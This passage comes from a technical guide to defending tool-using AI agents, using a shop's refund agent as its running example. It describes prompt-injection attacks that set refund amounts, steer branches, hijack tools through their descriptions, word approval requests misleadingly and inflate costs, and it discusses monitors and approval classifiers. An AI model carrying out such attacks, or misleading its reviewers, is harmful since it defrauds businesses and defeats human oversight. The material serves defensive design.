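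A validator outside the model can be tested without running a model. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) assumed that the attacker already controlled the model and sent 280 malicious tool calls straight to a validator running as a separate process. The validator blocked 98.9% of them with no false alarms. Fokou wrote both the validator and the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would block other attacks. The shop could still test its own host in the same way.

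### Six checks on one refund

Suppose order 4502 belongs to a different customer, who paid £60 with card 9915, and the shop has never dealt with account 6001. Each check in the table stops the bad call that the previous check let through.

| Check | Bad call it stops | Bad call it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and type: the amount is a number, the order has four digits | issue_refund(4417, "all of it", 7720) | issue_refund(4417, 38000, 7720) |
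| Value range: £0.01 to £250 | issue_refund(4417, 38000, 7720) | issue_refund(4417, 38, 6001) |
| Allowed recipients: accounts that have paid the shop | issue_refund(4417, 38, 6001) | issue_refund(4502, 60, 9915), prompted by the kettle customer's ticket |
| The user's permissions: only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket | issue_refund(4502, 60, 9915) | issue_refund(4417, 180, 7720) |
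| Order database: no more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds, and only to the card that paid | issue_refund(4417, 180, 7720) | issue_refund(4417, 38, 7720) for a scratch, when the shop's policy allows £10 |
| Origin of the arguments: no amount taken from an outsider's text | The same £38 call, with the amount copied from the ticket | issue_refund(4417, 10, 7720), with the amount from the policy, for a scratch the customer invented |

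The host can run the first two checks using only the call itself. It should refuse a call that fails either check rather than repair it, because its guess at what "all of it" means could be as wrong as the model's.

With an allowlist, the host accepts only the recipients listed. A list of forbidden recipients is much weaker, because an attacker can open a new account that isn't on it. But every recipient on the allowlist must be safe. In the EchoLeak attack, secret data left through a permitted Microsoft service that forwarded requests. Tools that fetch web pages also need an allowlist. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant and used its web reader to fetch pages from a private server on the company's network.

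For the permissions check, the host has to take the customer's identity from her login, never from an argument the model supplies. In another of Unit 42's nine attacks, a user obtained someone else's data by changing the reference to a record. It is the only one of the nine for which Unit 42 recommends neither stricter prompts nor content filters, only scanning the tool for flaws. The request looks ordinary, and the flaw is that the tool doesn't check who is making it.

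Least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the powers its task requires, can make some of these checks unnecessary. The shop could cut the tool down to issue_refund(order) and have the host look up the amount and the card. An injected sentence then cannot set the refund to £380, because the tool has no field for the amount. The agent can no longer give partial refunds, unless the developers add a second tool that offers a few fixed sums. An agent that only answers questions about deliveries needs no refund tool at all. However, *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) points out that a tool with no arguments can still change something. An argument check has nothing to inspect in that case, so the host still has to decide whether to allow the call.

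The host also has to make sure the call it approved is the one that runs. In SecureClaw, a trusted component writes out in a fixed form the whole request, including the caller, the recipient and the version of any document, and computes a keyed fingerprint of it. The approval applies only to that fingerprint. A separate executor, the only program that can reach the mail or payment service, recomputes the fingerprint and blocks the call if anything has changed or if someone has already used the approval. Ma and Schmid tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 70% to 61%.

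### CaMeL: following each value to its source

Unlike the others, the last check in the table needs information that the call doesn't contain. The number 38 looks the same whether it came from the order database or from the ticket, so the host has to record the origin of each value as the agent works. This is called provenance tracking. The best-known system for it is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

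CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a flaw that the CaMeL team found in this design. Suppose the plan is to find the manufacturer's email address in the kettle's manual and send the order details there. An attacker who plants instructions in the manual can't add a step to this plan, but can make the reading model return the attacker's address, so the order details go to the attacker.

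CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a program that tracks the data. In the shop, the planning model might write this (simplified) plan:

```
ticket = read_ticket(902)
order  = get_order(4417)
fault  = ask_reader("Which fault is reported?", ticket,
                    choices=["cracked", "scratched", "other"])
if fault == "cracked":
    issue_refund(4417, order.price, order.card)
elif fault == "scratched":
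    issue_refund(4417, 10, order.card)
```

The system works as follows:

1. The planner receives only trusted text: the host's request to handle ticket 902 about order 4417, the shop's instructions and the tool descriptions. It writes the plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan line by line. It stores the customer's words in the variable "ticket", and the planner never sees them.
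3. To fill in "fault", the interpreter sends the ticket to the reading model. An injection can make this model answer wrongly, but here the answer has to be one of three words.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions, so "fault" counts as untrusted because the ticket is.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the shop's rules, which are short Python functions. One might refuse a refund if the amount or the card has an untrusted source. Another might refuse an email unless its recipient is allowed to read everything in it.

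A note in the ticket that sets the refund at £380 can no longer change the amount. If a plan includes emailing order details to an address from the manual, the email rule blocks the email because the manual's author is not a permitted reader.

The ticket still determines which branch of the plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach, because the planner wrote every branch in advance. CaMeL can also treat a condition as a source, in which case it refuses, for example, to send an email if the decision to send it depends on a secret. With an equally strict rule for refunds, the shop could never pay one based on a complaint.

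### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The CaMeL team wrote that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other groups have since rerun CaMeL with newer models, and their results depend a lot on whether the rules in step 5 are switched on. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Rerun | Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL without rules | CaMeL with rules |
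|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | – | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | MiMo-v2.5 | – | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 50.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, all tasks, divided among several agents | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | – |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, all tasks, divided among several agents | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | – |

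In the banking test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the attacker succeeded in none of the 588 attacked runs that finished with the rules on, and in 5 of 622 with the rules off. The fixed plan therefore provides most of the protection in this test. Garby and colleagues explain that this is because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan for the honest task would never contain.

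In these results, the rules roughly halve the number of completed tasks and prevent only a handful of attacks. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so the results may understate the benefit. An attacker who knew the plan couldn't change would target the values that pass through it, and the rules stop those attacks whatever their wording. Each rule also applies to a single tool, so the shop could have strict rules for refunds and outgoing email and none for looking up a delivery date.

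Some of the loss comes from the benchmark, because several banking tasks ask the agent to pay the amount given in a file, and a rule against untrusted amounts has to block those payments. A shop that can look up the amount in its own records would lose less.

The planner's quality also matters. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) found that, under both CaMeL and their own extension of it, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost 40 percentage points and GPT-5.5 only 13. Most of the losses came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its plan, so it can't add one when it finds an unexpected result, as an ordinary agent can.

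GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack in that test without CaMeL, so the 13-point loss brought no measurable protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large contests. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5%.

CaMeL also uses more computing time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. Developers have to write and maintain the rules. They also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to handle that output before seeing an example.

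### Two successors and a cheaper alternative

Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, recovers many of the lost tasks. Its planner can "endorse" an untrusted value by declaring in the plan that the value may go into a sensitive call. The planner does this before any outside text arrives, so an injection can't influence which values it endorses. However, a planner that endorses too freely would undo the protection. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The completion rates are rough because there are only 16 banking tasks.

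Randori also closes gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In CaMeL, a variable gets a label when a branch of the plan changes it. If the plan skips the branch, the variable keeps its old value and has no label, even though the unchanged value also reveals whether the condition was true. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that their interpreter has no such leaks, apart from what a plan endorses and what an attacker could learn from a run that never finishes.

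Multi-CaMeL, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, covers agents that delegate work to each other. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads tickets and another sends emails, and both use CaMeL. If the first agent includes a summary of the ticket in its instruction to the second, the second agent's planner treats the customer's words as a trusted request. In a demonstration with three CaMeL agents, a planted database entry caused the agents to email applicants' details to an outsider in this way. Multi-CaMeL splits each message into two parts. The instruction may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. Those values are sent separately, and the receiving planner can't see them.

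This split eliminated the last successful attacks in the test, where the average success rate across five models had been 0.2%. GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. The split would help only organisations that run several agents, and they can't rely on provenance tracking without something like it.

A second model can also judge each call. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a supervising model sees the user's request and a summary of earlier steps but no raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the goal follows from the request and whether the arguments match what the user specified. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, and task completion fell by only 1.45% on average.

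This approach adds far less overhead than CaMeL, but the supervisor's verdict is a prediction rather than a rule. Ying and colleagues tested it only with handwritten attacks, not with an adaptive search like the one Nasr and colleagues used. When the supervisor flags a call, the agent can revise it once, and the revised call runs without another check.

### How one tool can take over the work of others

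CaMeL's planner treats tool descriptions as trusted text, so whoever writes a description can influence the plan. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, shows how a malicious supplier can exploit tool descriptions by presenting its tool as a useful companion to a popular one. For example, a tool for searching YouTube expects its input as a comma-separated list, and the malicious tool is described as preparing that list. The agent therefore calls the malicious tool first, which allows it to change the search terms. Another malicious tool, described as validating financial data, raised the share price by 10% before returning the data.

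A companion tool can also collect data without breaking into the other tool. For example, a tool presented as a way to verify a location can have an argument for the user's current address, which the agent fills in from the context.

Li and colleagues wrote a scanner that designs such a companion for a given tool, and ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. The agents used GPT-4o.

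| What the malicious companion achieved | Tools affected, of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called it before or after the real tool | 50 |
| It obtained data from the real tool's work | 48 |
| It altered the real tool's input or results | 45 |

The table counts a tool as affected if the attack worked in at least one of five trials, so it shows how many tools an attacker could exploit, not how often an attack would work. Among the affected LangChain tools, companions designed to run first did so in a median of five out of five trials. The 66 tools were the targets of the attacks, and the study doesn't show that malicious companions are common in real collections.

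Defences aimed at hostile text made little difference. On a sample of ten tools, the agent called the companion first in 78% of trials without a defence, 77% with a detector and 60% with spotlighting. The companion returned the kind of result stated in its description, with no stray instructions.

Planning before the agent sees any real tools didn't help either. Li and colleagues tested ACE, a system that writes an abstract plan and then finds the installed tool that best matches each step. They gave a fake fare-lookup tool a description closer to the plan's wording than the real tool's description was, and ACE chose the fake every time.

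In the shop, such a tool might be presented as a way to tidy up addresses before each refund. Its calls would pass every schema and value-range check. The shop's best protection is to install few tools and approve each tool's description. For routine refunds, the shop can also write the plan itself, so that order data goes straight from the database to the payment system. CaMeL's reader labels could stop the order history from reaching the address tool, but a tool that needs the address can still copy it.

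### Harm through permitted calls

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, so a rule about sources could have stopped the attacks only by forbidding all payments based on files. Without endorsement, Randori forbids these payments, so it can't pay a genuine bill from a file either.

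A customer who invents a scratch exploits the same limit, because no check on the call can establish the kettle's condition. The host can check another source, such as the warehouse's record that the kettle has come back, and the database check still limits the loss to the price of the order. Ma and Schmid describe a related failure that remains in their system, in which a rule is too coarse and permits an action involving the wrong person or object.

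A series of tool calls can cause harm even when each call is harmless on its own. For example, a shop may let an agent request returns and issue refunds, but require that expensive items be returned before they are refunded. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. Their program, CaMeLoT, maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule such as "never isolate a computer before a person has approved it". They wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL that tracked only untrusted values caught one.

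The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the score was predictable, but it does show a gap in rules that apply to one call at a time. A host without CaMeL can close part of this gap by recording the calls made for each ticket and checking new calls against that record. A record for one ticket won't reveal a pattern spread over fifty tickets, but the host can limit such patterns by capping the number of calls.

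Some tasks can't be fully planned at the start. For example, an agent that operates a website has to see each page before it knows where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares two ways of adapting the two-model design to such tasks. Planning once, with branches for what might appear on the screen, had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use, compared with 29.6 times for calling the planner again at every step. Neither figure includes the overhead of guarding against branch steering. Branch steering succeeded even with extra checks in place. In one attack, an advertising banner imitated a cookie notice.

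A planner may also write a plan that gets round the restriction. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, with the rules off, the planner wrote a loop that could carry out instructions to use any of its tools. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it let the file's author choose the calls. Developers can look for such plans and refuse them, but a user who wants an agent to follow a document is asking for this behaviour.

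Finally, a false statement can do harm even when every tool call is allowed. Suppose the poisoned manual gives a fraudster's telephone number as the manufacturer's helpline, and the agent emails it to the customer who complained. Every rule about recipients and readers allows this, because the message goes to her own address and contains nothing confidential. CaMeL keeps the manual from changing the plan, but if the plan is to use the manual to answer a question, the answer will contain what the manual says.

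The shop can reduce this risk by having the host write the most important details in a message. The host would take the refund amount, the telephone number and any link from the shop's own records and put them into a fixed template, and the model would write only the sentences around them. The host can then refuse a message if the model has added a number or link. This won't catch a false claim in words, such as advice that a cracked kettle is safe to use.

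## Limiting how often people are asked to approve actions

Some questions about a tool call need a person to answer them. No rule in the host can establish whether a kettle is scratched, but an employee can ask the customer for a photograph. The host can therefore hold a call until someone approves it. However, an attacker can use up the reviewer's limited attention, and a tired reviewer may approve a refund that she would have refused an hour earlier.

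### The Uber breach and its remedies

In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems by prompt bombing in the older sense of the term, which means sending someone repeated login requests. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web. Each login attempt sent the contractor a request, and the attacker was blocked until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and the company's internal messages.

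The main remedy is number matching. The login screen shows a number, and the employee has to type it into the phone app. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that someone who did not start the login cannot see the number, so an attacker gains nothing by sending hundreds of requests. The attacker would have to contact the employee separately and talk her into typing it.

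Capping the number of requests also helps, but less. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), Microsoft reported that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request the first time they see one. An attacker with a hundred stolen passwords could therefore expect one acceptance without sending anyone a second request. Microsoft later made number matching mandatory for approvals in its Authenticator app (ITPro, *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*). In *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards institute, NIST, now rejects approval by a tap alone and also recommends limiting the number of requests sent since the last successful login.

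A refused request may mean that an attacker has the user's password, because the phone shows a request only after someone has entered the right password. CISA advises companies to investigate refusals, and Weinert recommends changing the password automatically after a risky login attempt that the user did not approve.

### How agents multiply requests

An attacker can do the same through an agent without a password. Instructions in a ticket could make the shop's agent propose a £180 refund in ten slightly different forms, each of which someone must approve or reject. A faulty loop could do this without any attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents also look for another route after a refusal. Saying no can therefore produce more requests. OWASP lists the threat as "Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop" and includes artificial time pressure and needlessly complex decisions among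 the attacker's methods.

Number matching does not carry over to agents. It works because the employee who started the login can see the number on her screen. An agent starts its own actions, so the reviewer has no independent way to tell which ones are genuine. The host could make the reviewer type the refund amount before approving a refund. This would show that she had read the amount, but she could still be wrong about whether the customer deserved the refund.

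### How often people catch a bad request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. Users could approve this often without being careless, because most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do object when the question seems worth their time.

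In a direct test for Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check.

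People did better in two studies where bad requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of all requests were unsafe, and reviewers with an ordinary prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 7 of 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The tasks and participants differed too much for a close comparison, but the results fit the idea that people stop looking for bad requests when they rarely see one. A real shop would be closer to Anthropic's test than to these two studies.

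Fatigue can also lead users to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

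### Requests that hide the action

In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

If the agent writes the approval request, an attacker can make it misleading. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, describes an attack known as "Lies-in-the-Loop", in which an agent under the attacker's control gives a dangerous command a harmless summary or adds enough text to push the command off the screen. Weng's remedy is to have a trusted program outside the agent write the request from the actual call and tie the approval to that call, much as SecureClaw does with its fingerprint.

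This is easy for a refund, which consists of an order, an amount and a card, but hard for an agent that runs arbitrary commands, because the trusted program has to work out what each command would do. Weng built a prototype that flags any command it cannot explain. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary system tools and flagged 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect. A reviewer who received all those warnings would soon stop reading them.

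An approval request can be accurate and still leave out the reason to refuse it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, but the error occurred several steps earlier, when the agent made the file.

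They gave 80 volunteers one of four request formats and collected 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

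Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Also stating the combined effect produced a further gain that could be due to chance, and produced no further gain for violations that depended on several linked steps. Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests as the formats included more information. Even with the best format, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they took twice as long as with the short description.

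For the shop, the host could fill in a template like this one:

> Refund £180 to the card that paid for order 4630. The customer paid £180 and has had no earlier refund on this order. She reports a fault, but the warehouse has no record of a return. The shop cannot recall the money once it is sent.

Every fact here except the customer's report comes from the shop's own records. The host should show the customer's words separately and label them as hers, so that nobody mistakes a sentence in the ticket for part of the request. The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts show whether the user can undo an action.

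### Choosing which actions need approval

Suppose the shop has grown and its agents produce 200 approval requests a day. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each needs about 67 minutes a day. The table compares this with three other arrangements, using 33 seconds for a fuller request like the one above.

| Arrangement | Requests a day | Seconds each | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund and email, short request | 200 | 20 | 67 minutes |
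| The same, on a day when a poisoned manual adds 300 requests | 500 | 20 | 167 minutes |
| Every refund and email, full request | 200 | 33 | 110 minutes |
| Only refunds above £50, full request | 30 | 33 | 17 minutes |

The last arrangement gives each request more time and still takes a quarter as long as the first. A common way to achieve this is to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or reaches someone outside the company. This works well for a coding agent, which mostly edits files that its user can restore. It would remove few of the shop's requests, because refunds and emails both leave the company. The shop therefore also needs a threshold, such as £50, below which the host's argument checks decide everything. However, a customer who knows the threshold can claim £49 for an invented fault without a person reviewing the claim.

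The host can also group similar requests. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle, a reviewer can approve forty identical refunds with one decision. But a false claim is harder to notice among thirty-nine real ones, so the host should group only calls that match on the facts that matter and list any that differ. Permission "for the rest of this session" is riskier because it also covers calls that an injection may trigger later. Many Claude Code users had written standing rules that let the agent run practically any command.

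Yan tested standing rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Some of them chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but these users blocked only 39.6% of the actions that exceeded the task (97 of 245). They had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

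In a third group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that exceeded the task. These users blocked 53.9%, no more than those who answered all 18 prompts, so fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this study. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, since the lowest figure in Anthropic's test came after 50. Cutting requests probably helps most where there are dozens or hundreds, and even then reviewers need enough information to recognise a bad request.

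### Caps and bursts

A cap on approval requests limits the damage when an agent produces them faster than expected. The shop might allow three per ticket, after which the host stops the agent and passes the ticket to an employee. The shop also needs a cap across all tickets, because an attacker can open many. OWASP recommends thresholds of this kind and suggests spreading requests among reviewers. The host has to refuse the call when a request exceeds the cap or nobody answers it, because otherwise an attacker could get refunds paid by flooding the reviewer.

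Caps can also stop legitimate work. A customer returning six faulty items may need more than three decisions. An attacker could trigger the cap deliberately, using a poisoned manual that makes every kettle ticket reach it and sends all those customers to the staff. The shop would lose the agent's help with kettles until someone found the cause, but no false refund would go through.

A burst of requests is also a warning. In *Everything is Yes*, the security company Okta offers a search rule for logins that looks for more than three requests within ten minutes followed by an acceptance, which suggests that the user gave in. The shop could apply a similar rule to refusals and have the host end the task after two refused refunds on one ticket. If the agent continued, the injected text would stay in its context and could prompt a third attempt.

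If Claude Code's automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The user then has to answer requests from an agent that has just tried several things it should not have done. A notice listing the blocked actions would help the user more than another routine prompt. If no user is present when the limit is reached, Claude Code stops.

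### Automatic approval

Automatic approval replaces the human reviewer with a program. Claude Code's version, auto mode, allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Text injected into a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first stage flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower second stage rechecks those, which reduces the share blocked to 0.4%.

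Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Weng cites an independent test that also found substantial misses, especially when the limits of the task were unclear.

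Anthropic commissioned a separate test of 72 injection scenarios, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with permission checks off. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, so the test does not measure what an adaptive attacker could do.

By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

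A sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside, removes the need for many approvals. Anthropic describes its own as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The shop could let an agent search documents and draft replies in a sandbox, but the agent would have to issue refunds outside it.

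Anthropic's test suggests that routinely asking a person to approve commands that have passed the automatic check would add little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those 116. A reviewer adds more when she has information that the program lacks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending her the cases that the program cannot decide, with a note of what is missing. For the £180 refund, the missing fact is whether the item is faulty, and she can ask the customer to return it before the shop pays.

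## Estimating what one crafted input can cost

An attacker can run up the shop's bill without triggering an approval request. The host normally lets the agent search documents and read orders without asking for approval, because neither action changes anything, but the shop pays for every model call. The cost of one crafted text depends mainly on how many calls it causes and how often the provider charges for the same text.

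### How earlier returns add to the bill

The host resends the context with each model call, so the shop pays for earlier tool returns repeatedly. Some providers store the conversation themselves but can still charge for the earlier text at every call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the total.

Let P be the number of tokens in the first input, T the number in each tool return and N the number of model calls. The first call has an input of P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives:

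total input = N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

An ordinary kettle ticket takes six model calls, five that each request a tool and one that ends the task. With P = 2,000 and T = 500, the total is 12,000 + 7,500 = 19,500 tokens. Suppose an attacker controls the manufacturer's document service. He pads its pages to 5,000 tokens and has each page refer to another, until the agent has made 30 model calls. The total is then 60,000 + 2,175,000 = 2,235,000 tokens, about 115 times the ordinary total.

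| Size of each return | Model calls | Total input tokens | Compared with the ordinary ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 19,500 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 87,000 | 4.5 times |
| 500 | 30 | 277,500 | 14 times |
| 5,000 | 30 | 2,235,000 | 115 times |

Making five times as many calls costs more than making each call's result ten times as long, because the second term of the formula grows roughly with the square of N. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, the ordinary ticket costs about 6 cents and the attacked one $6.71. If 40 customers a day complain about that kettle, the daily bill for their tickets rises from $2.34 to $268.

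The formula ignores output and caching, and it assumes that the host keeps every return in full and that all returns are the same size. With caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, the attacked ticket would cost the same as 355,800 full-price tokens and the honest ticket the same as 6,000. This would cut the attacked ticket's bill by 84%, but it would still be 59 times the honest ticket's bill.

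Zhang and colleagues confirmed that old returns reappear in later inputs. They ran a three-page document search in eight sessions with GPT-5.5, accessed through a relay service. In one session they added 400 tokens of padding to the first return only, and each of the next three calls had 404 to 407 extra input tokens. In another they padded every return, and the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens, consistent with the formula. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions.

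### Keeping, dropping or compressing history

The host could save money by not resending old tool returns, but the agent may need them. To write the email about the kettle, for example, it needs the order record it read three calls earlier.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling history. The host either kept every return in full, replaced earlier returns with a note of their source, or used ordinary code to compress them into short summaries of facts. They ran 12 tasks in two versions with GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 4, for a total of 144 sessions.

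In the first version, each return repeated the facts gathered so far, so the agent didn't need the earlier returns. With GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all the returns cost 22% more than dropping the earlier ones and 21% more than compressing them. With Mistral Small 4, it cost 36% more than dropping and 30% more than compressing.

In the second version, each return contained a different record that the agent needed at the end. With dropping, each model completed 2 of the 12 tasks. With compression, one completed 11 and the other 10, about as many as with the full history.

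These savings are modest because each task had only three tool steps and returns of about two kilobytes. The formula implies larger savings in longer runs. Compression was also easier than it would be in the shop, since the tasks involved operations such as sums and majority votes on records with a known format. Ordinary code can reduce an order record to an item, a price and a date, but it can't do the same with a complaint or a manual. A model could summarise those, but the shop would pay for the extra call, and text in the manual could influence the summary.

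### One oversized return

A single tool result can make up most of the bill if it is large and arrives early. Suppose a customer attaches a 50,000-token document to her ticket. If read_ticket returns it after the first of six model calls, the provider charges for it in each of the remaining five, adding about 250,000 tokens. If the last tool returned the same text, the provider would charge for it once.

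*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of oversized tool returns on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The agent used the model Qwen3.8-Flash, and these runs included none of the paper's defences. Without an attack, the agent used an average of 179,400 input and output tokens per task. One return with 64 KiB of repetitive text (about 65,000 characters) raised the average to 285,500, and one with 512 KiB raised it to 912,800, about five times the normal figure. At roughly four characters per token, both increases are consistent with the host sending the text to the model about six times.

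Padding up to four returns per task with 128 KiB each raised the average to only 274,700 tokens, a smaller increase than this reasoning suggests. However, 43% of tasks failed, compared with 24% without an attack, so some runs may have ended early.

### Long answers and hidden reasoning

Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, and providers generally bill a model's hidden reasoning as output. An attacker can therefore raise the bill by asking for a very long answer, or by planting a difficult puzzle for the model to work through before it answers.

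Many earlier attacks used odd strings of characters to keep a model from ending its answer. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues) shows that ordinary instructions for impractical and meaningless tasks can also trigger excessive output, so the odd strings are often unnecessary. A filter that looks for strange text would miss these instructions. *ThinkTrap* (Li, 2026) describes an automated search for prompts that cause endless generation. One such prompt can overload a service, so the attack still works under strict limits on the number of requests.

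In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called Overthink, which adds a decoy puzzle to the input. The attack raised the average output of Qwen-3-32B from 638 to 8,743 tokens per request on one benchmark. The test capped output at 16,384 tokens per model call, which limits what one call can cost. But the cap applies to each call separately, so an agent that makes 30 calls could produce up to 491,520 tokens. *OTora*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, covers attacks that slow an agent down, either by lengthening its reasoning or by adding tool calls, while its answer stays correct.

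### Chains of unnecessary calls

In Zhou and colleagues' own attack, the attacker runs a tool server that still does its job but, before returning the result, requires several extra calls, each with a long list of numbers as an argument. If the agent shortens the list, the server requests it again. The agent eventually gets the correct result and answers the user.

The tests covered six models on single-tool requests from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. On BFCL, Mistral Large wrote an average of 87 output tokens per request with a benign server and 57,255 under attack, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase for any model was 66-fold. The attack worked and the agent still completed the task in 76% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With benign servers, completion rates were 84% to 100%.

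The extra work also slowed other users. When Zhou and colleagues ran a legitimate workload on the same hardware, its speed fell by about half. A shop that rents computers to run its own model might therefore pay the same bill while its customers wait about twice as long.

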